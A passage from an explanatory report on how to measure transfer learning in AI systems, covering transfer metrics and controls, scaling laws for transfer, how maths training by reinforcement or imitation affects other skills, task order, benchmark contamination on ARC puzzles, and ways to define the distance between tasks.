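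Asawa and colleagues also rank the agents by their reward with memory, measured against the same fixed baseline for every agent. Among agents that kept a notepad, GPT-5.4 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on this measure (8.0% against 3.5%), though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Sonnet was clearly ahead on normalised gain (18.2% against 7.8%). Sonnet benefited more from its experience but had started from a lower level.

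Some benchmarks of "continual learning" have no such control. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), agents work through series of five related professional assignments, and the best agent passed 47.7% of the levels. Feedback and a second attempt after a failure raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Neither figure measures transfer between assignments, because the benchmark doesn't compare these agents with ones that attempt the later assignments without having done the earlier ones.

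### What a transfer report has to state

A transfer score of 0.4 could mean that source training closed 40% of the gap to optimal performance, reduced the practice needed to reach a threshold by 40%, or increased the area under the learning curve by 40%. A report should therefore give the formula and any optimum, threshold or added constant it uses. Preferably, it should also include the learning curves with and without source training so that readers can calculate other measures.

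A report on a transfer experiment has to describe the control's starting weights, its harness, what it practised, and whether the comparison counts source training towards the total training used. For both the source and target tasks, the report should give the amount of practice and its unit, how the tasks differ, and when testing began and ended. If the tasks form a sequence, it should also give their order.

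Finally, the results should include the number of independent runs and a range of uncertainty. Gorski and Laird recommend bootstrapping, because transfer measures don't follow a simple known distribution. The evaluator draws a random sample from the completed runs, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. After doing this thousands of times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the results as the range. This doesn't work with only one pair of runs, because every sample would be the same.

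An adequate statement of the result might be: "Ten copies that had made 500 attempts at maze A needed a median of 400 attempts to solve maze B 80% of the time. Ten copies without that practice needed 1,000, and ten that had made 500 attempts at a card game needed 950." The maze practice saved 600 attempts at maze B, but only 100 in total after counting the 500 practice attempts. The card game practice saved only 50 attempts at maze B, so very little of the benefit came from practice in general.

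## Does a more capable model transfer more?

Transfer can measure how advanced a system is only if more advanced systems transfer more. One experiment with two of OpenAI's older language models, the smaller Babbage and the larger Davinci, suggested the opposite. The expectation still sounds plausible, since a good driver should learn more from van practice that she can use in a lorry.

The experiment came out of the fifth round of MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, which ran in the winter of 2023–24 according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. The researchers chose eight tasks, five mathematical and three made up of trivia-style multiple-choice questions. For every pair of tasks, they fine-tuned each model on 200 examples of one task and then on 10 examples of the other. The control was a copy of the model fine-tuned only on those 10 examples.

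Babbage gained more from the source tasks than Davinci did. The researchers concluded that generalisation is a separate capability and that, in their experiments, it grew more slowly with scale than specific skills did. They did not claim that this would hold for more capable models.

Transfer also depended on direction. In both models, practice with addition helped with subtraction much more than the reverse. In Davinci, practice with expressions containing only addition and multiplication helped with subtraction, but subtraction practice didn't help with the expressions. Babbage had more of these asymmetries.

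Some results are hard to explain by what the tasks have in common. Almost any source task raised the scores on a set of questions about faith, so the models were probably learning something general, such as how to give a short answer. Practice on the faith questions improved Babbage's science score more than its faith score, possibly because the science score had more room to rise.

### Room to improve

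A reader of the two models' results suggested that a ceiling effect may have limited Davinci's gains, since it probably did well on most of the tasks before any fine-tuning. The reader also thought that going from 50% to 100% is often much harder than going from zero to 50%, so equal gains in percentage points may not be equally impressive.

In a hypothetical example, practice on the source task raises a small model's score on the target task from 20% to 50% and a large model's from 90% to 97%. The table compares these gains in four ways.

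| Measure of the gain | Small model | Large model | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 30 | 7 | Small |
| Increase relative to the starting score | 150% | 7.8% | Small |
| Share of errors removed | 37.5% | 70% | Large |
| Log-odds | 1.39 | 1.28 | Small, barely |

The log-odds of a score $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. It suits the logistic formula behind Epoch's index, where it rises linearly with capability, but it is imprecise near the ceiling. With $n$ test questions, its standard error is about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. For 100 questions, that is 0.2 at a score of 50% and 0.59 at a score of 97%, where the result depends on three wrong answers. At a score of 100%, the log-odds is infinite. If all four tests are independent, an evaluator would need almost 20,000 questions in each to establish that 1.39 is really more than 1.28.

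The same reader also objected that larger models often need fewer examples, so 10 might have been enough to teach Davinci most of what it could learn about a task. The control would then have caught up before the researchers measured anything. In that case, source practice could have saved Davinci eight of the 10 examples and still shown up as zero transfer.

Neither objection proves that Davinci generalised better. The reader predicted high starting scores without examining the datasets. To find out which model generalised better, an evaluator would need target tasks on which both models start near the middle of the scale, and tests after zero, two, five and 10 target examples instead of only after 10. Expressing transfer as the amount of practice saved would also help, because that measure has no maximum of 100%.

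### Counting transfer in data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the benefit of pretraining by training language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models started from scratch, some were pretrained on ordinary text, and others were pretrained on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. Each model then trained on a limited amount of Python until it stopped improving.

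Their measure is the effective data transferred, $D_T$. It is the amount of additional Python that a model of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to reach the same loss as the pretrained one. A pretrained model with 40 million parameters that had trained on 300,000 characters of Python did as well as a model from scratch with about a thousand times as much. When Python was scarce, the results roughly followed a power law:

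$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

$D_F$ is the number of Python characters used for fine-tuning, and $N$ is the number of parameters. The table gives the fitted values.

| Pretraining | $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half other code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

A model with ten times as many parameters transfers $10^{0.38}$, or 2.4, times as much effective data. Fine-tuning a text-pretrained model on ten times as much Python multiplies the effective data transferred by only 1.5, and a hundred times as much Python multiplies it by 2.3. Adding other programming languages to the pretraining data multiplies the effective data transferred by about 3.5 when the model is fine-tuned on a million characters of Python, and by less when it is fine-tuned on more.

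By this measure, larger models transfer more. Models trained from scratch on the same small dataset did about equally well whatever their size, so the difference came from the larger pretrained models predicting the code better, not from a weak control. This doesn't refute the Babbage and Davinci result, because the source training here was a whole round of pretraining rather than 200 examples of one task. But it shows that an evaluator can get the opposite answer by measuring transfer in units of data and testing where scores are not close to the maximum.

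Hernandez and colleagues restricted the power law to cases where target data is scarce, meaning at most a tenth of what a model needs to get within about 1% of its best possible loss. When Python was plentiful, pretraining made small models worse. Models with a million parameters did better trained from scratch once they had more than 100 million characters of Python, and the pretrained ones never caught up, even with far more data than they could use. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, suggesting that pretraining can leave a model's weights hard to adapt. They took their training settings from models trained on ordinary text and did not check whether better settings would have solved the problem. They also tested only Python as the target.

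Later work tested other targets. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, kept the size of the model fixed at 2.8 billion parameters and varied how much pretraining it had received. He then fine-tuned it on five kinds of data and fitted the formula

$$L(p,f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

$L$ is the loss on the target data after $p$ steps of pretraining and fine-tuning on $f$ examples, and $E$ is the loss that training cannot remove. The exponents are not the same quantities as those in the previous formula. The new term, $G$, is the transfer gap. As pretraining increases, $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ shrinks towards zero but $G$ stays constant, so only more fine-tuning data can reduce the part of the loss that comes from $G$.

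The gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for an invented encyclopedia about people in a fictional universe. The fitted values imply that, after the model's 143,000 steps of pretraining, unlimited further pretraining would have removed about 20% of the remaining reducible loss on the mathematics papers but only 2% on the encyclopedia. A developer's conclusion about whether more pretraining helps transfer would therefore depend on which of the two they tested.

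The gap can also be small when the target is far from the pretraining data. The gap for the genome of a house cat was 0.55, less than for a statistics textbook (1.31), although the model had trained mostly on text. Barnett attributes this to the genome's high irreducible loss of 2.68. The sequence has little structure that the model could learn, so pretraining could make little difference.

The relative value of model size and pretraining also varies between fields. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that for image tasks, the amount of pretraining data mattered most, then model size, then the amount of fine-tuning data. Barnett cites a study of bilingual language models in which model size mattered more than pretraining data. In 370 experiments with models trained on protein sequences, performance on many tasks did not improve with larger models or more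 pretraining.

### What else improves when a model practises maths

Developers train current models heavily on mathematics, because a program can check the answers, and hope that the gains transfer to other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models trained this way. They used four maths benchmarks, four that need other kinds of reasoning, such as programming and planning, and four that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation.

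Their Transferability Index compares the gain outside maths with the gain in maths. For each group of benchmarks $g$, they average the relative improvement over the model's score before the training:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g} \frac{R_b^{\text{after}} - R_b^{\text{before}}}{R_b^{\text{before}}}, \qquad \text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{maths}}}$$

$B_g$ is the set of benchmarks in the group and $R_b$ is the score on benchmark $b$. An index of 50 means the other scores rose half as much as the maths scores, in relative terms. A negative index means they fell while the maths scores rose.

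The training method made the clearest difference. Some developers used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions, usually from a stronger model. Others used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own correct solutions. In the published comparison, all nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning had a negative index on the tasks that need little reasoning, from −3.1 to −166.3, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning had a positive one.

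The size of the model had no such consistent effect, as three families show.

| Model family | Method | Size | Index, other reasoning | Index, little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL (Qwen2.5) | Reinforcement learning | 1.5B | 93.7 | 104.5 |
| SimpleRL (Qwen2.5) | Reinforcement learning | 7B | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| SimpleRL (Qwen2.5) | Reinforcement learning | 14B | 59.9 | 76.6 |
| S1.1 | Supervised | 7B | −25.3 | −166.3 |
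| S1.1 | Supervised | 32B | 13.4 | −36.8 |
| OpenThinker2 | Supervised | 7B | 24.6 | −34.6 |
| OpenThinker2 | Supervised | 32B | 16.0 | −24.5 |

The smallest SimpleRL model has the highest index. In the other two families, the larger model lost less on tasks that need little reasoning, but the smaller OpenThinker2 model did better on other reasoning tasks.

The methods are hard to compare across these models because the models had different starting points. Seven of the nine supervised models started as assistants, which could already follow instructions and so had a lot of ability to lose, while all six reinforcement-learning models started as base models, which had more room to improve. Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment in which they trained three copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 maths problems. One copy learned by reinforcement, and the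 other two imitated correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The solutions contained long reasoning for one copy and were more direct for the other.

| Copy | Index, other reasoning | Index, little reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | +79.6 | +29.3 |
| Imitating long reasoning | +68.6 | −41.2 |
| Imitating direct answers | +741.5 | −250.2 |

The copy that imitated direct answers seems to have transferred nine times as well as the one that learned by reinforcement. This is because the index divides by relative improvement on maths, which was only 18% for this copy compared with 176% for the reinforcement copy, and because almost the whole numerator comes from one planning benchmark, ACPBench. The base model scored 10.7% on ACPBench and the copy scored 69.3%, a relative gain of 548%. On the other three benchmarks in the group, the average relative change was slightly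 negative.

Without ACPBench, the indices calculated from the published scores are about +15 for reinforcement learning, zero for imitating long reasoning and −25 for imitating direct answers. Including ACPBench raises the first two to about 84 and 86, but the published indices are 79.6 and 68.6, which put reinforcement learning ahead. The conclusion that reinforcement learning transfers better to other reasoning tasks is therefore sounder than the index meant to support it.

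The losses on tasks that need little reasoning are easier to see in the raw scores. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, the base model scored 69.2%. Reinforcement learning left the score at 70.0%, while training the model to imitate long reasoning reduced it to 42.3%. Huan and colleagues also asked the trained models to write a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets, and compared their word choices with the base model's preferences. The ranking of the chosen word had shifted at 14 places in the email from the copy trained by reinforcement learning, and at 158 in the email from a copy trained by supervised learning. Many of the shifted words in the supervised copy's email, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", are typical of long reasoning about maths. Because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, it apparently changes less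 of how the model writes about other subjects.

### The same practice in two different models

Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with almost the same maths problems and two starting models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The Gemma model had already been trained as an assistant. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, on some of their 18 benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, MC-TACO tests common sense about time, and LiveCodeBench and DELTA test programming.

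| Benchmark | Qwen, reinforcement | Gemma, reinforcement | Qwen, supervised | Gemma, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | +11.9 | +2.0 | +12.2 | −0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | +5.9 | +0.3 | −10.6 | −21.6 |
| DELTA | −0.2 | +4.3 | −8.4 | −9.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | +4.9 | −2.2 | +13.7 | −5.3 |
| ACPBench | +11.8 | −4.3 | +7.5 | −19.7 |
| Tool use | −8.2 | +9.3 | −26.8 | −34.0 |
| MC-TACO | +13.5 | −8.4 | +16.7 | −9.1 |

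Supervised fine-tuning again lowered scores more overall than reinforcement learning did, but it also produced the largest gain on GPQA-Diamond. Reinforcement learning raised one model's score and lowered the other's on most of these benchmarks, although both models had the same practice.

The starting level may explain part of this. On ACPBench, Qwen rose from 54.3% to 66.1% and Gemma fell from 69.3% to 65.0%, which narrowed the gap between them from 15.0 points to 1.1. On MC-TACO, the gap narrowed from 26.5 points to 4.6. An evaluator who saw only the changes would wrongly think that maths practice had made the models more different on these two benchmarks.

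Some of the apparent forgetting may be a formatting problem. After supervised fine-tuning, both models scored 0.0% on two benchmarks, one of which asks them to tell factual statements from invented ones. Even guessing should score higher than that, so the models had probably stopped answering in a form the scoring program accepts.

The two experiments also give conflicting results for the same base model. The table compares its scores before and after reinforcement learning on maths. CoQA tests whether a model can answer conversational questions about a passage, and HaluEval is the benchmark with invented statements.

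| Benchmark | Huan and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ACPBench | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 |
| CoQA | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 |
| IFEval | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 |

The two experiments' final scores on ACPBench agree, but their starting scores differ by almost 44 points. Both started from the same base model, so the lower starting score of 10.7% presumably reflects the test setup, as does most of the gain behind the index of +741.5. On IFEval and HaluEval the starting scores are close, but one experiment found a gain and the other a loss. The training runs differed in length (140 steps against 200) and in some settings, which was evidently enough to change whether transfer was positive or negative.

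Cheng and colleagues theorise that identical practice can help one model and harm another because reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model chooses each strategy it already has. They analysed an idealised model that picks a strategy and then carries it out. Under their assumptions, training leaves only the strategies with the most support from related training problems, and the model chooses among those in the same proportions as before. Suppose two models have the same four strategies for a new problem and always succeed if they pick one that works.

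| Strategy | Favoured by maths training? | Works on the new problem? | Model J picks it | Model K picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | No | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | No | Yes | 10% | 40% |
| 4 | No | No | 40% | 10% |

Before training, both models solve the new problem half the time. Training removes strategies 3 and 4. Model J then picks strategy 1 and succeeds in 80% of attempts, while model K does so in 20%. The starting scores could not have predicted this difference. In the theory, supervised fine-tuning is riskier because it keeps only the strategies that the written solutions happen to use. If those solutions all used strategy 2, neither model would ever solve the new problem.

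Transfer can also be negative when a model gets one attempt at each problem but positive when it gets many. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, maths practice lowered Gemma's success rate on a single attempt from 9.1% to 7.3%, but raised the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 16% to 30%. To benefit from that gain, a user must be able to check many answers and pick out a correct one.

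### The order of practice

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects (maths, science, logic or puzzles), then tested it on all four. The logic problems are about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows the change from the first training step to the last, in percentage points.

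| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Practice on logic problems about liars and truth-tellers improved the model's maths score almost as much as practice in maths. The logic problems are unlikely to have taught it algebra. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned a lot of maths in pretraining, which practice in any subject could bring out. In logic and puzzles, which were probably rarer in its pretraining, only practice in the subject itself helped much.

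The science column needs more caution because its gains could come entirely from the model learning to answer in the right form. The science test, GPQA, is multiple choice with four options, so guessing gives 25%. The model started at 8% to 11%, which suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer. It reached 19.6% after practice in maths, a gain of 9 points, and 21.5% after practice in logic, a gain of 13 points. Both scores are still below the guessing rate.

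Yang and colleagues then trained the model on two subjects in turn. (They tested these models separately from the ones above, so the scores in the two tables aren't comparable.)

| Training | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|
| The tested subject alone | 82.8 | 38.3 |
| Maths, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, then maths | 77.8 | 25.4 |

When maths came last, the model predictably forgot some science. Its maths performance was also worse, even though it had just practised maths, so the earlier science practice must have made the maths practice less effective.

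Whether science practice helps or hurts the maths score depends on how much maths practice follows it. With no maths practice, it raised the score by 20.8 points. With a full maths course afterwards, it lowered the score by 5 points compared with the maths course alone. This resembles the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues found, where earlier training helped models with little target data but hurt small models with a lot of it. An evaluator who measures only the head start can report strong positive transfer from a source task that lowers the system's final score.

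The differences were larger with three subjects. Logic, then maths, then science gave an average score of 70.0%, while the reverse order gave 56.3%. The reverse order also gave a lower logic score (63.8% against 87.3%), even though logic came last. Mixing all three subjects from the start gave the best average, 71.9%, but the best maths score, 84.0%, came from the order that started with logic. These results are all for one small model, and nobody has shown that the same orders would be best for a larger one.

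### Separating the model from its training

An evaluator can say that one model transfers more than another only if the difference persists when the training changes. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, it sometimes did not. After reinforcement learning on maths, Gemma's score on DELTA rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while Qwen's stayed at about 11%. After supervised fine-tuning instead, Gemma's score fell to 0.5% and Qwen's to 3.0%. The solutions used for fine-tuning came from a larger Qwen model, so they were closer to how Qwen already wrote. An evaluator who had tried only one method would have attributed the difference to the model, when it came from how well the training matched the model.

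A fair test would therefore train each model with at least two methods, tune the settings separately for each combination, and try the source tasks in more than one order. It would include target tasks of varying difficulty, so that each model starts some of them near the middle of the scale, and compare the models on the tasks where both do. If one model needs less practice on the target tasks than the other in nearly every combination, it is reasonable to attribute the difference to the model. The power law of Hernandez and colleagues comes closest to this kind of evidence, because they varied model size over four orders of magnitude and kept the training method the same. It supports a link between size and transfer when pretraining is followed by training on Python, but no one has established such a link when practice on one task is followed by practice on another.

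## Checking that the new task is new and how far it lies from training

If a system has already learned the target task in pretraining, it may score close to the maximum without any source practice. This ceiling effect can make the practice look useless in a transfer experiment. In a test of learning speed with no control condition, the same familiarity makes the system look like a fast learner. A gain is also more significant when the source and target tasks are further apart. A 20-point gain on one maze after practice on a similar maze is unremarkable, but the same gain on completing a tax return would be very surprising.

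### How the ARC puzzles became familiar

The official tests for ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's original puzzle set, and ARC-AGI-2, its harder 2025 successor, use puzzles that developers cannot see. The ARC Prize Foundation nevertheless believes that leading models have become familiar with both sets. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which contained the words "Target is Green (3)" and later called 6 magenta. ARC displays 3 as green and 6 as magenta, but the model had received grids of plain numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours.

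Someone assigning two of ARC's ten colours at random would have a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right, so Gemini 3, which did get both right, had very probably seen ARC data. This doesn't show that it had trained on enough of that data to raise its score. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, and a model could learn the colour code from text about them.

The Foundation also describes how a model could come to solve new puzzles through practice rather than adaptation. A developer has a model write puzzles in the same style and solve them, checks the solutions with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats this for millions of puzzles. If each puzzle combined three of 50 basic operations, there would be 19,600 combinations, and a million generated puzzles would cover each about 50 times. A private test puzzle would still be unique, but the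 model would already have practised its combination. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar example: a model that has seen three school maths problems may have to reason about the fourth, but after 10,000 it can treat the next as routine. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this "knowledge overfitting" and leaves open whether developers did it deliberately.

According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that the best system of 2026 scored 91.25%. These scores alone can't show how much of the improvement came from better adaptation and how much from better preparation. The question remains even if a developer did no training on the test tasks. For example, one of Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 submissions used weights that had already gone through reinforcement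 learning.

Testing models on newly made puzzles is a more direct check. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five models on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and on 50 new ones that their team made by hand. The last column shows how far each model's log-odds fell from the public puzzles to the new ones.

| Model | Public puzzles | New puzzles | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
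| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 45.0% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 64.0% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 31.0% | 2.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 24.0% | 2.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 17.0% | 2.1 |

The new puzzles are probably harder than the public ones, so familiarity with the public puzzles may not explain the whole drop in scores. Beger and colleagues estimate that the new puzzles' difficulty lies between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and they checked only that at least one team member other than its author could solve each puzzle. Four of the models' scores fell by similar amounts, which harder puzzles alone could produce. Claude's score fell less and overtook Gemini's, but Claude used about twice as many tokens on the new puzzles as Gemini or GPT-5.4. To separate novelty from difficulty, the same group of people would have to try both sets. If they found the sets equally hard, familiarity would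 be a much better explanation for the models' lower scores.

### Keeping a target new

Keeping test tasks private prevents a model from memorising them, but gives little protection against training on similar tasks if the public tasks are of the same kind. ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public puzzles for every private one. In ARC-AGI-3 most of the games are private, and the Foundation designed them to have a wider range of mechanics and little overlap with the public games. Training on imitations of the public games should therefore help less, although a developer could still generate and train on a much broader range of games.

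The public games may no longer be new to recent models. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released after the games became public. The researchers hid the benchmark's name and the games' real names, but they acknowledge that a model might still recognise a game by how it looks or responds.

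Games can also be too similar to each other. ARC Prize's designers considered two games insufficiently distinct if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

This test is weaker than it sounds. Let $a$ and $b$ be the lengths of the shortest programs for each game, and $j$ the length of the shortest program that solves both. Two games are too alike if

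$$j \le \frac{a+b}{2}$$

But the joint program also solves the game with the longer solution, so $j$ can't be less than the larger of $a$ and $b$, which is at least their average. The condition therefore holds only if all three lengths are equal. Suppose each game needs 100 lines, 80 of which they share. The joint program has 120 lines, a saving of 40%, so the games pass as distinct. If one game needs 150 lines and the other needs 50 of those same lines, the joint program has 150 lines, a saving of 25%, and the games pass too. Real programs are rarely the shortest possible, so in practice the test will also remove some other cases, but it mainly removes near-duplicates.

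A more informative number would be the share of the shorter program that the longer one contains, $(a+b-j)/\min(a,b)$, which is 80% for the first pair and 100% for the second. Neither measure can show whether a model's pretraining data included a similar game, because both compare only the games the evaluator has.

Another remedy is to invent rules, as Ghosh and colleagues did with their artificial languages, and generate as many examples as the test needs. The new examples must still follow from what the system has seen. In one ARC puzzle, each row of a 3 by 3 grid contains a grey cell whose position determines the row's colour. An existing program for generating further examples also makes wider grids, where it divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to which region contains the grey cell. Nothing in the original puzzle suggests these regions. When Beger and colleagues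 asked models to write programs for the rules and tested those programs on examples from this broader collection, accuracy fell to about 3%, which reflects the examples more than the models.

### What "near" and "far" can mean

By 2002, a century of research had not settled whether far transfer occurs in people. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued that this was because researchers were comparing studies in which the tasks were far apart in different ways. They proposed nine dimensions, three for what transfers and six for the context. The table adapts them to AI agents.

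| Dimension | Nearer | Further |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed procedure | A general principle |
| Performance change | The same steps, faster | A better approach |
| Memory demands | The prompt names the skill to use | The agent must realise that the skill applies |
| Knowledge domain | Biology to botany | Science to art |
| Physical context | The same harness | Different tools and controls |
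| Temporal context | Immediately afterwards | After 50 other tasks |
| Functional context | One puzzle to another | A puzzle to paid work |
| Social context | Working alone both times | Alone, then in a team |
| Modality | Text to text | Text to images |

An agent might handle a new subject well but fail when its tools change, so Barnett and Ceci consider it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. An evaluator can instead change one dimension at a time. Beger and colleagues did something like this by keeping each puzzle's rule but asking the model to do different things with it, such as write a program for it, repair a wrong example or work backwards from the output. GPT-5.4 solved 84.2% of the public puzzles in the usual way but passed all five of the other tests on only 46.6%. Passing five tests is harder than passing one, and if the results had been independent, it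 would have passed all five on only 34.0%. But models were also inconsistent. When they had written a correct program for a rule but got another question about it wrong, their answer agreed with the program only 21.1% of the time.

Unless researchers state the dimensions on which tasks differ, the label "far transfer" depends on who applies it. *Inhibition Plasticity in Older Adults* reserves "far-far" transfer for tests of a different ability from the one people practised. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* counts a comprehensive test of working memory as far transfer even if people practised a working-memory task. The review's author knew of no official method for deciding what counts as far transfer.

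### The circularity problem

The researchers who compared Babbage and Davinci also suggested measuring the similarity of two tasks by how much practice on one helps with the other. Suppose practice on task A raises model L's score on task B by 30 points and model M's by 5. By this definition, the tasks are similar for L and dissimilar for M. Nobody could then say that L was better at far transfer, because any large gain would mean that the tasks were similar, which makes far transfer impossible by definition.

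The circularity affects only claims about how well a system transfers across a given distance. The evaluator can still compare L and M on the same pair of tasks without knowing the distance, and can use transfer to measure similarity if the aim is to predict something else. For instance, *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) infers similarity from how well a network trained on one task does on another without further training, and uses it to study the best order of tasks.

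One way to avoid this problem is to calculate the distance by comparing the tasks themselves. *Structural Similarity for Improved Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes such measures from those based on performance. For two simple games, a program can compare the reward for each move and the position it leads to. Another measure is how much code the target task adds to a program for the source task. In the example with 80 shared lines, the target adds 20 lines.

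An independent measure of the distance between tasks can still be irrelevant to transfer. For example, two games may share most of their code but look so different that no learner notices the similarity. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) proposes that a smaller distance should ideally mean more positive transfer, which an evaluator can check only by measuring transfer. The check isn't circular if the evaluator tests the distance measure on one group of learners and then applies it to another.

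Some measures also depend on a particular network. They represent each task as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare the lists. *An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks* (2020) warns that embeddings are not unique and that it is hard to know whether the resulting distances reflect the difficulty of transfer.

Averaging over many learners is more practical. Suppose practice on task A raises the scores of nine reference models by an average of 20 points on task B and 5 on task C, so B counts as nearer to A. A tenth model gains 22 points on B, which is about average, and 15 on C, which is three times the reference average. This comparison is not circular, because the tenth model's results are not used to define the distances.

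The resulting distance depends on which reference models are used. If they were all trained on similar text, the same pairs may be easy for all of them for reasons that don't apply to a different kind of system. A small average gain can also mean that the target is hard to learn or that the models could already do it, so the comparison needs control conditions and reference models with room to improve.

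### Building the distance into the tasks

Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, build all their tasks from known parts, so they don't have to estimate how far a new task lies from training. Their puzzles resemble Sudoku on a 6 by 6 grid, with each number from 1 to 6 appearing once in every row and column. Each "world" adds two to four rules from a pool of 49. One rule, for example, makes each number in the last row three higher than the number in the same column of the first row, starting again from 1 after 6.

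They trained small networks with about a million parameters on 2,000 puzzles from each of 500 worlds. One version received a symbolic description of the extra rules with each puzzle, and another received two solved puzzles from the same world. The control received neither. The table shows the share of test puzzles that each version completed without errors.

| What was new in the test | Control | Description | Solved puzzles |
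|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5% | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| The combination of familiar rules | 65.4% | 98.5% | 95.4% |
| Pairs of familiar rules that never occurred together | 63.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% |
| A rule, but every pair of its parts was familiar | 56.7% | 79.0% | 90.8% |
| A rule, with a pair of parts that never occurred together | 52.1% | 34.6% | 65.0% |

The last two rows of the table use the same test puzzles, but in the last row the networks were trained on rules that link rows and never on rules that link columns. Adding worlds with other column links to the training raised the description version's score from 34.6% to 79.0%, although the tested rules were still absent from training. An evaluator therefore needs to know both whether a rule is new and which of its parts appeared together in training.

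This design also avoids the circularity, because the training set defines the distance before anyone measures transfer. In the last row, both versions were tested at the same distance from training. The solved puzzles helped, but the description left the network 17.5 points below the control. Gangloff and Hůla suspect that a network which always receives a description never learns to infer rules from the grid. When they removed the description from half of the training puzzles, the score rose to 58.8%, above the control. Both versions had scored about 98% on new combinations of familiar rules before this change, so a test at that level alone would not have revealed the weakness.

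The five kinds of novelty do not form a single scale of distance. Both versions did better on a new rule with familiar pairs of parts than on new pairs of familiar rules. The results also come from one type of small network, which started with no knowledge. With a pretrained language model, an evaluator can control what the source training adds, but pretraining may already have included Sudoku variants with linked columns.

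### Reporting transfer over distance and two budgets

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, May 2026) proposes reporting transfer as a curve instead of a single number. The curve shows performance on the target task as a function of two adaptation budgets: how many target examples the system receives and how many decisions people make for it, such as choosing a prompt or a learning rate. The evaluator repeats the measurement for targets at several distances from the source.

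Suppose system P reaches 80% after 1,000 examples without human help. System Q needs only 50 examples, but an engineer makes 30 choices during the process. Q ranks higher if we count only examples, while Kriuk favours P because P does the work that Q leaves to the engineer. Which system is cheaper depends on the price of examples and of the engineer's time, so it is useful to publish both the number of examples and the amount of human help. Reporting the human help would also reveal the work someone put into building a harness for a particular game.

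Kriuk proposes a definition but reports no measurements. The human budget also has no natural unit. Choosing a learning rate and designing a harness could each count as one decision, so a log of decisions should also record the hours people spent on them. The full design, with four distances, five amounts of data and three levels of human help, requires 60 measurements per system, or 300 with five repeats.

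### Choosing a set of targets

An evaluator who wants to make a claim about distance can choose the targets as follows:

1. List the parts of the source task and the ways in which a target could differ from it, using Barnett and Ceci's dimensions as a checklist.
2. Build or select several targets at each distance, including new examples of the source task itself and at least one unrelated task. Record which parts, and which pairs of parts, appear in the source training.
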